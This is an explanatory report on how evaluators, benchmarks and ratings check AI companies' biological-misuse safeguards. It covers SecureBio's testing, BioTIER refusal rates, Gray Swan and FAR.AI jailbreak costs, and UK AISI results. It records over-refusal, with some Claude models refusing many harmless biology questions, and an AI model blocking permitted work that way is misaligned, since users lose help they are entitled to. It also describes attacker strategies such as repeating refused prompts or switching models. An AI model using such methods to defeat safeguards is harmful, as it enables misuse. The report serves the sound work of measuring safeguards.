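SecureBio shows its report to the developer before publication. Under the redaction rule, the developer can point out confidential business information but has no authority to remove an unfavourable finding. The two sides could still disagree about whether an unfavourable detail is also confidential, and readers would not know about the disagreement unless one side mentioned it.

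To further protect its private questions, SecureBio forbids developers to train on any part of its tests, withholds the answers, and reports only overall scores so that nobody can target individual tasks. It also plants markers in the test files to help detect leaks. But when a developer runs the model on its own servers, the evaluator has to send the questions there, so secrecy depends partly on how the developer handles them.

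SecureBio's summary of its GPT-6.2 work came out fifteen days after OpenAI's card, a lapse that readers can confirm, at least on a strict reading of the publishing rule. Readers can't see another failure, a developer's influence over the scope of testing. To address it, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose that the evaluator record a plan before testing starts, then document and justify any change. If the evaluator published that plan, readers could see which tests were later dropped.

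Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 helps readers judge an evaluation only after an evaluator has gained access and carried it out. It doesn't establish whether the same evaluator could test the next model without the developer's goodwill. They reached this view by studying African evaluation projects and joint exercises between government institutes, none of which concerned biological weapons. But SecureBio is in a similar position when it tests unreleased models, because it designs the tests but OpenAI decides whether to give it access to a model.

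### Four days instead of twenty

OpenAI and SecureBio agreed on five business days of testing for GPT-6 Astra. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), SecureBio narrowed the scope of its work to fit and then got only four. Comparing its work with the AEF-1 standard led SecureBio to publicly disclose the shortfall, but did not get it more testing time.

That engagement also produced the score that OpenAI later corrected on the Astra card because the web search settings did not match. Nobody has shown that haste caused the mistake, but people with only four days tend to skip work like checking the settings of earlier runs.

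SecureBio had longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. It had 15 weekdays from first access to final report, inclusive, but had the updated launch candidates for only the last six. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. He expects this to get worse.

Short tests find some faults more reliably than others. SecureBio needed only five working days to discover that a whole layer of refusals was nearly absent, because a standard set of requests exposes a fault that large. Finding a universal jailbreak takes longer. UK AISI's campaign against OpenAI's safeguards in 2025 ran for months. If testers find no jailbreak in a week, they may only have run out of time.

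Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, blames the short testing windows on the companies, which he says "have all the bargaining power". Kalkar and colleagues complain more broadly that developers largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what the public sees. Several of them work at evaluation organisations and would gain from better terms, but the GPT-6 Astra timetable supports their complaint.

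The evaluator must also take the developer's word for which version it is testing. SecureBio's summary on GPT-5.6 Sol describes the main checkpoint as one "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate". A developer can have good reasons to change a model after testing, such as fixing problems the testers found.

SecureBio's figures suggest that a model's score before release can differ from that of a later version. In its April report, the more recent GPT-5.5 checkpoint scored 53.2% on the test of rare specialist knowledge, with a margin of 0.6 points. In the GPT-5.6 Sol summary, the new model scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at roughly 59%, about six points higher than the pre-release figure. The model may have changed between the April checkpoint and its release, or SecureBio may have used different settings or scoring for the later figure.

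### What evaluators owe to developers

SecureBio has several other sources of income. In its review of 2025, it announced a multi-year grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It also won a contract with CAISI and then, as part of a consortium led by the research group FAR.AI, one with the European Commission. SecureBio will supply the Commission with biological tests and develop new ones over three years. It asks developers to cover the costs of some assessments and takes no funding for others.

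Outside income helps an evaluator turn down a developer's money, but the evaluator still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. In a disclosure that NPR quotes, however, it said that its work with non-public models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

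Even without any threat from the company, an evaluator that wants to be invited back might leave out a test it expects to go badly, or choose the milder of two accurate descriptions. Neither choice would break a rule about funding or redaction, and readers would be very unlikely to notice.

Social ties may have a similar effect. Kalkar and colleagues cite research by Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, who found that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. People who think alike may overlook the same attack. Such overlap is hard to avoid in biology because few people know enough about both virology and AI to test the safeguards.

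SecureBio's record provides some evidence against the worst version of this worry. It published the low refusal rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio then disclosed the four-day window and the missing refusals. However, the missing refusals were fixed before launch, which was a good outcome for OpenAI. A harder test of independence would be if an evaluator found a serious flaw, the developer released the model anyway, and the evaluator had to decide whether to announce the flaw that day.

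Nothing obliged OpenAI to fix the refusals. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope themselves, and that no rule requires them to act on evaluators' findings. It wants the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some legal liability if they submit to testing and address the risks. SecureBio could benefit from this proposal, as an obvious candidate to carry out the evaluations, but the proposal would also give developers a reason other than goodwill to act on findings.

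### Evaluators at other developers

SecureBio's reports on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra all concern OpenAI, and SecureBio's role at Anthropic is less clear. *SecureBio*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists several automated tests that the organisation helped to develop, some with the consultancy Deloitte and the research company Signature Science. Anthropic could have run these tests itself. SecureBio didn't need access to the model to help design them, and design work alone wouldn't have given it results to publish.

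SecureBio publishes scores for models including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are less informative when the model's safeguards are on. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's human pathogen test, so its high score is based on fewer than 10% of them. The questions a model answers may also be easier than the ones it refuses.

The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, accepts that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independent methods and bring in missing expertise, but recommends them "where appropriate". That wording leaves room for a developer to decide that a particular model does not need one.

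Google, Meta, xAI (which NPR calls SpaceXAI), OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House on 29 September. NPR reports that it includes a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on safety practices. Neither signing it nor including SecureBio's virology test in a system card shows that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has let a biological evaluator test an unreleased model and publish the results. A developer can run SecureBio's test itself.

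## Public tests of refusals and of resistance to attack

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test its safeguards without the developer's invitation. Several organisations now test dozens of models and publish the scores. Some ask a model dangerous questions in plain words and count the refusals. Others attack the safeguards and record how often they fail, or how much effort it takes to break them. The two methods can give very different impressions of the same model.

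### How BioTIER works

SecureBio runs BioTIER, the question set it used in its work for OpenAI, on models that are already public. The set has 542 prompts in three tiers. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts by hand, and reviewers had to reach consensus on each one over three rounds (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026, *BioTIER*).

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
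|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the highest-risk topics | Nobody, apart from specially vetted safety testers |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research knowledge with notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and harmless questions close to dangerous topics | Everyone |

A model on general sale should refuse all 398 prompts in the top two tiers and answer all 144 in the bottom one. SecureBio reports both scores because a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything.

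Marshall and colleagues gave each model each prompt ten times, as a single question with no tools or follow-up. If the developer's filter blocked the request, they counted a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the reply contained the specific information requested. Partial answers and answers with warnings counted as answers, while replies that offered only general background counted as refusals. This rule is stricter than the one SecureBio used for GPT-5.5 in April. The three grading models agreed about 96% of the time.

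The 52 models tested refused between 5.6% (DeepSeek-V3.1) and 96.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) of high-risk prompts. No open-weight model reached 50%. Eight of Anthropic's models refused more than 90%, but its older Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 28.1%, so the developer's name did not reliably predict a model's refusal rate.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's most cautious models, including Sonnet 4.6, which answered only 76.3%. Its mistaken refusals were concentrated among the questions closest to dangerous topics, so its safeguards seem to block too many harmless questions near those topics, but not biology in general.

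A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is judging risk well or is just generally cautious. Brkic, Weidener and Jovanovic argue in *RefusalBench* that ranking models by refusal rate alone misranks them on biological research prompts. They use sets of three prompts that share the same framing and differ only in how risky the biology is, so a difference in refusals reflects the risk and not the wording.

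SecureBio has ties to the companies it scores. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues say that funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the manuscript. Developers can also get the prompts to test their models before release, and there is a risk that they will train their models on them. SecureBio withheld some prompts to check for this.

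### What a refusal rate of 66% means

GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of the high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones, according to SecureBio. SecureBio's summary gives no margin of error. If the 66% figure covers all 398 high-risk prompts, its standard error is the square root of 0.66 × 0.34 / 398, or about 2.4 percentage points, and the 95% interval is roughly 61% to 71%.

This interval shows how far the score might have moved if the experts had written a different 398 prompts of the same sort. The prompts cover only 29 topics, and a model that refuses one question on a topic will probably refuse the next, so the true margin is likely to be wider. Asking each question ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers but does little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

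The score also combines two tiers of prompts that call for different treatment. A rate of 66% means about 263 refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol could have refused all 249 prompts in the top, most dangerous tier and only 14 of the 149 in the middle tier. That would be close to what SecureBio recommends for verified researchers. It could also have refused every middle-tier prompt and only 114 in the top tier. Neither extreme is likely, but both would give the same score. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) recommends that developers break such results down by category of biological risk and also report false alarms on harmless prompts.

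### Attackers don't ask average questions

A model with a high average refusal rate may still answer the particular questions an attacker needs answered. The four models with the best refusal scores, all Claude models, had an average refusal rate of about 95%, but a single topic accounted for 42% to 45% of their failures. They answered up to 83% of the prompts on this topic, which Marshall and colleagues keep anonymous for safety. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on it.

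An attacker can also repeat a prompt that a model has refused. For part of their analysis, Marshall and colleagues counted a model as refusing a prompt if it refused at least seven times out of ten, so a user who asked ten times could still get up to three answers. By that rule, 10 of the 398 prompts were refused by all 52 models. When the rule required ten refusals out of ten, the number fell to four.

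An attacker can also try a different model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding other models raised the total only to 388. Four leading closed models, tested together in July, answered about 60% between them. Claude Opus 4.8 contributed nothing to that total. Its refusals stop people from misusing Opus 4.8, but they protect the public much less if another model of similar ability will answer.

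BioTIER records whether a reply contains the requested information, but not whether the information is correct or whether anyone could act on it. In this respect the test makes models look less safe than they are, so Marshall and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound on access to information. The bound applies only to direct questions in English, because BioTIER includes no jailbreaks, other languages or long conversations.

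LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* introduces 46 fictional research tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard and 61 legitimate ones. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 1% to 62% on the hazardous tasks and from 7% to 74% on the legitimate ones. The best result on the hazardous tasks was far below the best on BioTIER, probably in part because a model has to notice the hazard before it can refuse. With only 46 hazardous tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction.

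Developers cite favourable results from these tests. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) cites a LatchBio analysis in which Grok 4.6 was the strongest model at refusing disguised and hazardous tasks while still completing routine work. Publicising a good score is reasonable, but a company is less likely to publicise a bad one.

### Safeguards change after launch

While preparing their paper, Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER again on four leading models, with the same prompts and grading. Three of the models had changed a great deal within weeks.

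| Model | High-risk prompts refused, first run (May 2026) | Second run (2 July 2026) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

SecureBio's post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives Gemini's rise as "almost 30%", which is correct if it means percentage points. The model refused about 60% more prompts than before. The post also reports a fall for GPT-5.5 Pro, but the paper's figures for the second run are for GPT-5.5.

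Randomness can't explain changes this large. The prompts stayed the same, and with nearly 4,000 answers per model (ten runs of 398 prompts), chance would move a score by only about two points. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model itself. By July, nearly all came from a block outside the model, which suggests that Google had added or tightened a filter. Gemini still answered harmless questions almost exactly as often, so the extra protection had little effect on ordinary users, at least on these prompts.

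SecureBio now repeats the test regularly, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports two changes from the first month. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of high-risk prompts in early October and about 80% a month later. Claude Opus 5.5 refused around 99% throughout, but the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November. SecureBio traced both changes to the filters around the models.

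The October figure of 37.3% for Opus 5.5 means the model was refusing about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts. Only 60 of the 144 are close to dangerous topics, so at least 30 of the refusals must have been about ordinary biology. By 5 November the model was refusing about 62 prompts, and nearly all of those could have been close to dangerous topics.

A system card can't record changes that happen after the developer writes it. Google published its card for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, months before the stricter filter showed up in SecureBio's results. A customer who wanted to know why Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had become more helpful would have had to look in the card for two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published on 9 November. In that card, Anthropic said it had continued to reduce its classifiers' false positives since releasing Fable 5.1.

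The same model name can also cover more than one version. In August 2026, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users an updated GPT-5.6 Sol, while its coding product Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. For this reason, Sudarshan and Righetti want developers to report on safeguards for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model.

Regular testing fills only part of this gap. SecureBio sends its prompts through the API, and the same model may have different filters in a chat app. The scores also can't show whether a developer loosened a safeguard deliberately or by accident. OpenAI might have decided that GPT-5.5 was refusing too much, or not have known that the refusal rate had dropped until SecureBio measured it.

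### Gray Swan's tracker

Unlike BioTIER, which tests how models respond to plain requests, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests how they respond to attempts to get round their safeguards. Its biological benchmark covers 54 models and uses single-message and multi-message jailbreak attacks that seek help with biological weapons. The score is the chance of a break, meaning that the safeguards fail, within one attempt, so lower is better.

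In mid-November 2026, Gray Swan scored GPT-6.2 Astra at 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 3.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 6.2%. The tracker's front page gives no margins of error, so the small gap between the two OpenAI models may mean nothing. The scores also don't show how useful the answers were to an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra's score is close to the 2.7% failure rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on its own jailbreak prompts, but the models and attacks were different, so the similarity doesn't confirm either figure.

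Gray Swan sells AI security products and services, so it stands to gain customers when people worry about jailbreaks. It may also want to keep good relations with the developers it scores, since they are possible customers. The tracker's change log lists a result for an Nvidia model under the label "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan appears to score at least one system that it helped develop. It has published an independence policy and invites people to report errors. However, it keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which also stops outsiders from rerunning the test.

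### From one attempt to many

Attackers can try more than once, so a score of 6.2% can understate their chance of eventually succeeding. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Attempts | At least one break, at 6.2% per attempt | At 2.9% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 27% | 14% |
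| 10 | 47% | 25% |
| 20 | 72% | 44% |
| 50 | 96% | 77% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 95% |

At a success rate of 6.2% per attempt, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 11 attempts. Halving the rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, so the difference between the two columns only changes how long a persistent attacker would take to succeed.

Real attempts are not independent, however. The table would be right if every attack worked 6.2% of the time, but the average would also be 6.2% if 6.2% of attacks always worked and the rest never did. Repeating a failed attack a hundred times would then achieve nothing, while anyone with a working attack would succeed every time. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

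Gray Swan's contests, in which people compete to break models for prizes, suggest that success is very uneven among participants. One summary on the tracker covers 4,508 attackers who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each, and broke a model in 2.8% of attempts. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone who sent 1,200 messages would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever did. Many participants may have given up after a few messages, which would explain part of the difference. The rest would come from differences in skill and from hard targets. The summary isn't specific to biology, so it is only a rough guide to biological safeguards.

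Some of these dependencies help the attacker. A person who reads the model's replies can learn from each failure, and someone who finds a working method can pass it on to people with no skill. Others help the developer, which may notice a run of suspicious requests and ban the account before the fiftieth attempt.

### The cost of a universal jailbreak

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures resistance by how much an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models, using a toolkit that automatically combined known kinds of attack. It counted an attack as universal if the attack succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking, then estimated the cost of finding such an attack.

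Finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that works in every field tested, cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, adding expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

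GPT-5.6 Sol did well on FAR.AI's test within weeks of answering about a third of BioTIER's high-risk questions. OpenAI had described the safeguards for that launch as "our most robust yet". FAR.AI's result is consistent with that claim, but the BioTIER score was no better than GPT-5.5's in May, and an attacker doesn't need a jailbreak for questions the model already answers. The safeguards may have been strong where OpenAI applied them, but OpenAI and SecureBio may have disagreed about which questions the model should refuse.

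Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the opposite pattern. By early July it refused nearly three-quarters of BioTIER's high-risk prompts, a higher share than GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI reported at the end of that month that breaking the model's safeguards cost less than $300. A filter that stops plain questions may stop few disguised ones, so buyers and regulators need scores for both refusals and resistance to attack.

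### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has measured how much expert time it takes to get past safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems. The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. A jailbroken model gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

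The report's best-known comparison is between two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Both tests targeted biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply an already public vulnerability against the earlier model. The later one required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of work, about 40 times as much effort. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

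This is good evidence that developers can make attacks much harder, but a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend, and the attack on the first succeeded quickly because someone had already published a method. The institute also found wide differences between models released at about the same time, and basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some of them. Even within a single category of misuse, some forbidden requests got an answer without any jailbreak. BioTIER later found many such answers in biology.

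More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Using data from a public contest run with Gray Swan, the institute compared models' scores on a general science test with their resistance to attack. Test scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much effort developers put into building and testing their defences.

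Seven hours is only one working day for one specialist, and once a universal jailbreak exists, the next person can use it in minutes unless the developer has fixed the flaw. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and no newer edition appears to have come out, so the 40-fold figure does not directly measure the safeguards on models from 2026.

### What a failed search can show

One successful attempt disproves a claim that nobody can get past a safeguard. The chatbot transcripts that experts gave The New York Times in April 2026 are evidence of this kind. A genuine transcript of a chatbot giving dangerous help shows that the safeguards failed at least once, but not how often they fail, because people rarely send a newspaper the conversations in which the safeguards worked. A company can also fairly point out that an alarming passage may be wrong, or of little use to someone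 without laboratory skills. Readers would need a specialist's assessment of the full text to judge that.

A single successful attack counts less against a more modest claim. If a developer says only that breaking its safeguards is slow and expensive, a jailbreak found in ten minutes contradicts the claim, but one that took an expert several weeks may support it. Testers who report a successful attack should therefore say how much time and money it took.

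A search that finds nothing shows only that the amount and kind of effort the testers made was not enough. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, for example, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. This rule covers only attempts like the ones the testers made, so it puts no limit on the success rate of a method that none of them thought of.

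The same reasoning applies to red-team hours. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of safeguard testing across three campaigns in 2025. It did not say that the testers found nothing, but suppose they had found no universal jailbreak. It would then be unlikely that comparable testers need less than about 1,700 hours, on average, to find one. Now suppose that 1,000 equally skilled people each spent two hours trying after launch. If the average were 1,700 hours, they would have about a 70% chance of finding a jailbreak between them. The public could therefore find a universal jailbreak in the first week after launch even if a large internal effort had found none.

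Companies also search for flaws through bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who find and report one. A successful report alerts the company to a real weakness, which it can then fix. The UK AI Security Institute mentions bounties as a way to identify and defend against common attacks already spreading online. Bounties can serve that purpose without proving that a safeguard is sound.

An unclaimed prize is much harder to interpret than a claimed one. If searching for a jailbreak costs $14,000 and the reward is $10,000, few people will search seriously, so the prize may go unclaimed because the reward is too low rather than because the safeguard is strong. Someone who wants to use or sell a jailbreak has no reason to report it. Readers would also need to know how many people took part, how long they spent, what they were allowed to try, and whether the rules let them publish what they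 found.

Gray Swan answers some of these questions for its contests by counting failed attempts as well as successful ones. The contests have paid out more than $1 million. In the November 2026 contest, GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of 24 models to break, but attackers still succeeded in 0.3% of their attempts against it.

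## Company ratings and commitment trackers

Several groups grade developers on their documents instead of testing their models, because testing takes much more access, money and expertise. A rating condenses policies, system cards and news reports into a score that a journalist, investor or legislator can use. A commitment tracker records what companies promised and whether they did it.

A rating depends heavily on which documents the graders read, how they weigh them and whether companies can respond. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine. The two groups made almost opposite choices on these points.

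| | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Safety frameworks only | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a company survey |
| Graders | SaferAI's own researchers | Seven outside experts |
| Weights | Fixed in advance for 65 criteria | Each expert weighs the 37 indicators as they see fit |
| Company's part | Graders rescored frameworks that companies updated during the study | Companies could answer 35 questions before grading, and can ask for corrections afterwards |

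### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues ignored system cards because a framework is an ongoing commitment, while a card may describe something a company did once. They also wanted to avoid favouring large companies that publish more. They expected low scores because their criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades.

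Each criterion gets one of seven scores. A company scores 0% if its framework doesn't mention the matter, 50% if it takes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we may consider" scores lower than one worded "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four dimensions, another did it for governance, and two more checked all the scores. The team published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so readers can challenge any of them.

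| Company | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 49% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 35% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 20% | 15% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 25% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 23% | 21% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
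| xAI | 5% | 16% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 8% | 18% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 12% | 7% | 7% | 5% | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues take this as evidence that companies could promise much more than they do.

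G42, an Emirati company, had the third-highest score, but SaferAI helped write its framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Safeguards are scored under risk treatment, and a company's overall score can hide how it did there. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored 40% for safeguards against misuse, but Google finished 14 points behind overall, largely because of governance. xAI published a five-step account of how someone might use AI to design a biological or chemical weapon. Stelling and colleagues call it the industry's leading example of a published risk model, but xAI had the lowest score for risk treatment.

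The study calls safeguards against misuse "deployment measures". These are the criteria that matter most to someone trying to check a biological safeguard:

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| A precise description of the safeguards for every threshold | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and G42 50% |
| Proof that those safeguards are sufficient | Nobody above 25% |
| Verification by a third party that they are sufficient | OpenAI and G42 25%, Anthropic 10% |
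| A measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1% | Nobody above 10% |
| Repetition of the safeguard stress tests by a third party | Anthropic 50%, OpenAI 25%, the other ten at most 10% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | Everyone 0% |

OpenAI and G42 scored 25% on third-party verification for describing a process that they may choose not to use. As the last row shows, no company in the study had promised in its framework to let an evaluator write its own conclusions, which SecureBio insists on doing.

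### When outside verification replaces the other scores

For most criteria, the study takes a weighted average. For others, it takes the higher of two scores, because a company can reach the same goal in different ways. For example, a company that doesn't robustly evaluate its own models can still get full marks by asking outsiders to do it. The reasoning is that an auditor can check what a company does even if the company has promised little in public.

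The published results suggest that this rule applies to deployment measures. OpenAI and Anthropic scored differently on third-party verification, yet both scored 40% for deployment measures overall. Weights of 60% for describing the safeguards and 40% for proving that they suffice reproduce that total:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

Third-party verification would then count only if it scored higher than this average. If *D*, *P* and *V* are the scores for the description, the proof and the verification, the deployment score would be the larger of 0.6*D* + 0.4*P* and *V*. Four invented companies serve as examples.

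| Invented company | Description | Proof | Verification | Average of description and proof | Deployment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 25% | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 50% | 25% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
| C | 10% | 0% | 90% | 6% | 90% |
| D | 75% | 50% | 0% | 65% | 65% |

Company C says almost nothing about its safeguards but firmly commits to having an outsider verify them. It scores 90%, higher than company D, which describes its safeguards well and gives some evidence that they work. This ranking is reasonable if a competent outsider does the verification, but C gets the score for the commitment alone. It would still get 90% if it hired a weak assessor, or if a good one found that the filters failed.

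The rule also gives no credit for some real improvements. Company D could raise its verification score from 0% to 50% and gain nothing. So far the rule seems not to have affected any real company's deployment score, because none has scored above 25% for verification.

### Biology in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation and publishes its Index about twice a year. Its staff gathered evidence for the latest edition until 3 June 2026. The experts then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six domains.

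Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The report lists OpenAI's grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text, but the discrepancy matters very little because a C+ is worth 2.3.

Most of the overall grade covers subjects unrelated to biology, such as watermarks, whistleblowing, military contracts and lobbying. The most relevant domain, Risk Assessment, has six indicators, three of which concern outside checks: independent review of the company's evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties. If an expert weighted the six equally, those three would make up a twelfth of the overall grade, and they cover every kind of risk, not just biological ones.

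The evidence sheets that the experts received are more useful than the grades, because they set out the biological evidence company by company.

| Company and model | Biological evidence in the sheet | Outside involvement it lists for biology | Risk Assessment grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Stronger protections needed; CB-2 not reached | A partnership with Dyno Therapeutics on one test | C+ |
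| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | High, below Critical | SecureBio, CAISI and a bounty for universal jailbreaks | C+ |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Below the company's alert threshold | Unnamed testers and a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories | C+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | "High risk" without safeguards, moderate or lower with them | None | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | No risk level given; results similar to Grok 4's | None | D− |
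| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral | No details of any biological evaluation | None | F |

Three companies got a C+ on quite different evidence. According to the sheet, Anthropic and OpenAI released the versions they had tested, while Google changed its model after the final round of safety evaluations and described the changes. The grade does not show this difference, which someone checking a biological claim would want to know about.

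The experts were harsh about outside checks, finding that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its evaluations. They also found that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay outside testers. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how external testing related to internal use, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad use by its own staff.

They also concluded that no company had run a human uplift trial on the models in the Index. The laboratory trial listed for Google seems to come from its report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, which would explain why it didn't count.

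A good grade in this domain would mean that a company tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, not that its biological filters work. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) says more generally that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform in use.

### Trackers of company promises

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). More companies signed later. After the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, released a Seoul Commitment Tracker that rated what each company had done.

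The Midas Project found that companies had fallen short but credited several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with addressing biological misuse, according to its press release in Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. This shows that the companies' policies cover the danger, but not whether their safeguards are effective.

Continued tracking keeps missed deadlines visible. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai). In June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either company.

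| Tracker or rating | What it records | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Commitment Tracker (Midas Project) | Whether companies kept their Seoul promises | Released after the deadline of 10 February 2025; later upkeep unclear |
| AI Lab Watch (Zach Stein-Perlman) | What companies do to avert catastrophic risks, with scores | Last update listed: 15 September 2025 |
| AI Safety Claims (Zach Stein-Perlman) | The safety claims that companies make | Last update listed: 1 September 2025 |
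| SaferAI's ratings | The contents of safety frameworks, with scores | Updated July 2026 |

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute listed these update dates for Stein-Perlman's two sites and for SaferAI. Stein-Perlman's sites had not been updated for about ten months by then, so they omitted a whole generation of models and Anthropic's rewritten policy. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the frameworks that companies have published but does not grade them.

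Changes to a commitment are harder to detect than failures to meet it, because a company can replace the old text. The clearest biological case is the rewording of Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which ConductAtlas recorded and Anthropic calls a clarification. A record of both versions can't settle whether that description is fair, but without one, a reader of the current policy wouldn't know the wording had changed.

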